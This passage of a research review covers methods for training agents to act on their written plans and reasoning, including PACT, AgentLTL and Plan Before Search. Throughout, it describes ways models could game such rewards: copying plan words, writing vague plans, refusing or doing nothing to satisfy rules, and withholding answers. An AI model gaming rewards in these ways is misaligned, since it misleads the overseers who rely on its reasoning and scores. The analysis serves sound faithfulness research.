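The link between written reasoning and answers can even weaken during such training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. Where the trained model's reasoning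 neither influenced nor explained its answer, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Such small puzzles may not need written reasoning, so the result may not carry over to long coding jobs.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models solved arithmetic problems with hints, and 75% of the hints were correct. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the answers came to depend more on the hint than on the written reasoning. Accuracy levelled off near 75% both with this training and with most of the methods designed to prevent reliance on the hint.

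### Keeping the plan and repairing the action

In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate phones and computers through their graphical interfaces. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, writes some reasoning and outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The "plan" here is only the next action stated in the reasoning. In one example, the agent writes that it will tap a + button but then outputs a command to launch the app.

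An obvious remedy is a bonus for actions that agree with the plan. Cai and colleagues object that a model could earn it by changing a correct plan to fit a wrong action, or by faithfully carrying out a wrong plan. PACT therefore has no such bonus. It relies on a reference action, a correct next action that comes with each training example, to decide what to keep:

1. The model writes eight responses to each of 16 prompts. A program scores their format and how well each action matches the reference, and GRPO computes the advantages.
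2. Another program looks for one explicit next action in the last four sentences of the reasoning. It selects responses whose plan matches the reference action but whose actual action matches neither the reference nor the plan.
3. In the selected responses, PACT replaces the advantage on the plan's tokens with max(advantage, 0). This removes any penalty for the plan but keeps the penalty for the wrong action.
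4. PACT copies each selected response and replaces the wrong action with the reference action. An extra training term makes the reference action more likely than the wrong one after the same reasoning.
5. Training updates the model with the GRPO loss and the extra term, then starts again with new prompts.

All other responses get ordinary GRPO training. For example, if a correct action follows a wrong plan, PACT doesn't train the model to make the action match the plan.

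The baseline is GRPO with the same reward, training examples and starting model (a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B). Two further versions add parts of PACT. The first repairs wrong actions whether or not the plan was right, and the second repairs only the responses selected in step 2, without protecting their plans.

| Training | Phone tasks completed (AndroidWorld) | Desktop tasks completed (OSWorld) | Consistency, given only the goal | Consistency, given step instructions |
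|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 60.3% | 40.9% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| With repair of any wrong action | 61.2% | 41.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| With repair only after correct plans | 62.9% | 42.6% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| PACT | 69.0% | 44.2% | 89.7% | 87.6% |

The consistency figures come from AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone sessions with 8,444 steps. Repairing wrong actions whether or not the plan was correct made the agent less consistent than the baseline, though it completed slightly more tasks. This method trains the model to take the right action even after a wrong plan, which plausibly teaches it to disregard its plans. Repairing actions only when the plan was correct restored consistency, and protecting correct plans produced most of the gain on phone tasks.

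PACT completed only ten more of the 116 phone tasks than the baseline, and twelve more of the 369 desktop tasks. Chance could explain part of these gains, although the four versions rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

The consistency gain is also smaller than the percentages suggest, because they leave out responses in which the scoring program couldn't identify a plan to compare, and PACT produced more of these. As a share of all 8,444 steps, consistent actions rose from 81.5% to 83.4% when the agent was given only the goal, and fell from 85.1% to 84.7% when it was also given step instructions. The program looks for keywords, so it can mistake a remark about an app's "Home" tab for a plan to press the phone's home button.

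A smaller test gives better evidence that repair works. Cai and colleagues took 23 steps where the baseline had written a correct plan but launched an app instead of following it. They gave each model the baseline's exact reasoning and had it produce only the action. PACT produced the right action all 23 times. The baseline produced it 13 times, which suggests that many of its original errors were close calls. Both partial versions did about as well as PACT, so the improvement came from repairing actions rather than from protecting plans.

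Protection seems to help the model write correct plans. On 24 other steps where PACT and the version without protection both acted consistently, PACT's plan was correct 18 times and the unprotected version's 13 times. The rest of the time, the models carried out wrong plans. In another example, the task was to turn on location access, which was already on. The model misread the switch, planned to tap it and did so.

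PACT would be difficult to apply to a coding agent. Scoring against a single reference action would count one of the two correct repairs to line 42 as an error. PACT's selection program also rejects plans that mention several steps at once, so PACT doesn't train an agent to finish a ten-step plan.

### Rewarding adherence to a procedure

*AgentLTL* deals with whole procedures. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write a given plan as rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A rule for a coding agent could be:

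G(edit → F test)

G means "at every point", and F means "now or later". The rule requires the agent to run the tests at some point after every edit. The sequence "read, edit, test" satisfies it, but "read, edit, test, edit" violates it because no test follows the last edit. A similar-looking rule in their language, Before(edit, test), compares only the first edit with the first test, so both sequences satisfy it.

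A program checks the trajectory against all the rules, each of which has a weight:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

If three rules have weights of 4, 3 and 1, a model that breaks only the second scores 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. This score gives the model some credit for a partly correct run, unlike a reward that depends only on the final answer.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short exercises with artificial tools that do simple arithmetic. The model might have to call one tool, choose the next according to the result, and then add up the outputs. A program worked out the correct trajectory for each exercise and derived the rules from it. The reward had three parts:

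reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness to the correct trajectory

During training, average compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770, the answer score from 0.296 to 0.728, and closeness from 0.301 to 0.782. An answer score of 0.728 means that 70% to 73% of the answers were correct, because a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1.

The model also improved on tasks outside its training set. On two kinds of procedure that Elkoussy and Perez had kept out of training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. On familiar procedures with new tool names, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents fall back on workflows from training, and recommended fine-tuning models to follow whatever plan they receive. Elkoussy and Perez's results are a small step towards that goal.

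It is less clear that the compliance reward caused the improvement. The rules and the closeness score both come from the correct trajectory, and with these tools, a model that makes the right tool calls has almost reached the answer. The results compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so they don't show how well rewarding only the answer would have worked. Higher compliance also doesn't always go with more correct answers on these tasks. Among models without this training, Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance of 0.87 and got 43% of answers right, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a compliance of 0.74 and got 94% right.

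Rules can also reward inaction. An agent that never edits a file satisfies G(edit → F test). Elkoussy and Perez found a similar problem when agents answered questions about code. One rule required every name and number in an answer to appear in a tool's output. When the prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer from evidence or refuse, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but about three quarters of the answers that satisfied it were counted as incorrect. Most of the increase came from refusals, which contain nothing to check. This rule wasn't part of the training reward, but a model rewarded for satisfying it could learn to refuse.

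### A plan reward based on shared words

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, reward agents for keeping to plans they write themselves. Their agents answer questions that need several searches. The agent first lists sub-questions, then works through them in order, writing a thought before each search. The plan reward compares each sub-question with the thought for the same step, using the F1 score:

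F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the sub-question + words in the thought)

Suppose the plan says "Find who directed Jaws" and the thought is "I need to find who directed Jaws before I can look for the director's birthplace". The two texts have 4 and 15 words and share 4, so F1 is 8/19, or 0.42. The reward uses the average over all steps, S:

plan reward = 1 if S > 0.25; otherwise S

Without the threshold of 0.25, Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy its plan word for word into its thoughts, and training collapsed at around step 90. The threshold prevented this by giving no extra reward for overlap beyond it, but a thought that repeats the sub-question exactly still gets the full reward.

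The reward also doesn't depend on the search itself. An agent could write the thought about *Jaws*, search for something unrelated and get the same plan reward. It could also choose its searches based entirely on the latest results and add a few words from the plan to each thought. In both cases the agent would get a perfect score, even though the plan doesn't influence what it does.

Qian and colleagues observed a mild form of this. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct directly with the plan reward, it produced plans in the right format, but its thoughts were generic and had little to do with the sub-questions. To address this, they first trained models on 4,500 example runs from a small model that had already learned to plan.

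The plan reward counts only when the answer shares no words with the correct one. This keeps it from interfering with successful runs, but also means an agent isn't penalized for ignoring its plan if it still finds the answer. Removing the plan reward lowered average accuracy on questions that need several searches by 1.7 percentage points for one model and 2.5 for another. The reward seems useful, but these results don't show that the agents depend on their plans.

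### What exists for coding agents

No published study appears to have trained a long-horizon coding agent by rewarding it for carrying out its own written plan. The closest work, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), instead used a given workflow that included reproducing the bug and running tests. A 36-billion-parameter model proposed several actions at each step of a bug fix, and a judge model chose which one to execute using four equally weighted criteria, one of which was how well the action followed the workflow. The researchers then trained the model to imitate 500 of the runs whose patches passed the tests.

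Before this training, the model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36.6% after imitating runs that only had to pass the tests, and 42.6% after imitating runs in which a judge chose among five actions. Behaviour changed less, with the agent running tests in 87.8% of runs with the judge and 81.7% without it, and writing a separate reproduction script in 9.8% and 6.6% respectively. The judge had also seen the correct patch and could steer the agent towards the right code, so it is impossible to tell how much the workflow criterion contributed.

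Other methods reward useful steps without checking whether the agent had planned them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for example, combines test results with scores for intermediate steps in reinforcement learning. Choosing good steps also matters when a model learns by imitation. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that the model copies both the good and bad steps that led to a passing patch.

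A coding agent rewarded for following its own plan could score higher by writing plans that commit it to less. For example, almost any run would fulfil the plan "Look at the code and fix the bug." A reward for phone agents in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) has a similar weakness. A thought that clearly contradicts the action earns less than 0.5, but one too vague to check earns about 0.5, so a model that is unsure what it will do can avoid a low score by writing a vague thought. The coding agent's reward would also have to allow for justified changes of plan.

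### Matching the text and matching the computation

PACT and the two reward schemes compare a model's actions or later writing with a written plan. None of them tests whether the plan reflects the model's internal computation. In the experiments on tool calls, probes could sometimes predict a model's decision before the model wrote any reasoning. If the model then writes a plan to make that call and does so, its action matches the plan even though the decision came before the plan.

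Some methods go further and train models to make their answers depend on the written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added their measure of dependence to the reward, dependence rose and accuracy stayed about the same. *CRoS* (2026) gives a similar reward, but only for correct answers. A model might still game such a reward by working out the answer early and withholding it until the reasoning is complete. Cutting the reasoning short would then change the answer, even though the model hadn't used the text to find it.

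Making a model's actions depend more on its written reasoning isn't always desirable. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted plausible reasoning for the wrong action into 400 choices from the household game ALFWorld. The original model followed this reasoning 81.75% of the time, and the trained model followed it 28.25% of the time. The trained model is harder to mislead, but in these cases its written reasoning is a worse guide to what it will do.

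*Why2Speak* comes closest to comparing a model's stated reasoning with its internal computation. In training, a correct decision receives 30% more reward if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. The paper then uses probes to compare the type of intervention represented in the activations with the type stated in the reasoning. It uses the probes only for evaluation, so training rewards decisions that depend on the reasoning text but does not directly reward text that accurately reports the activations.
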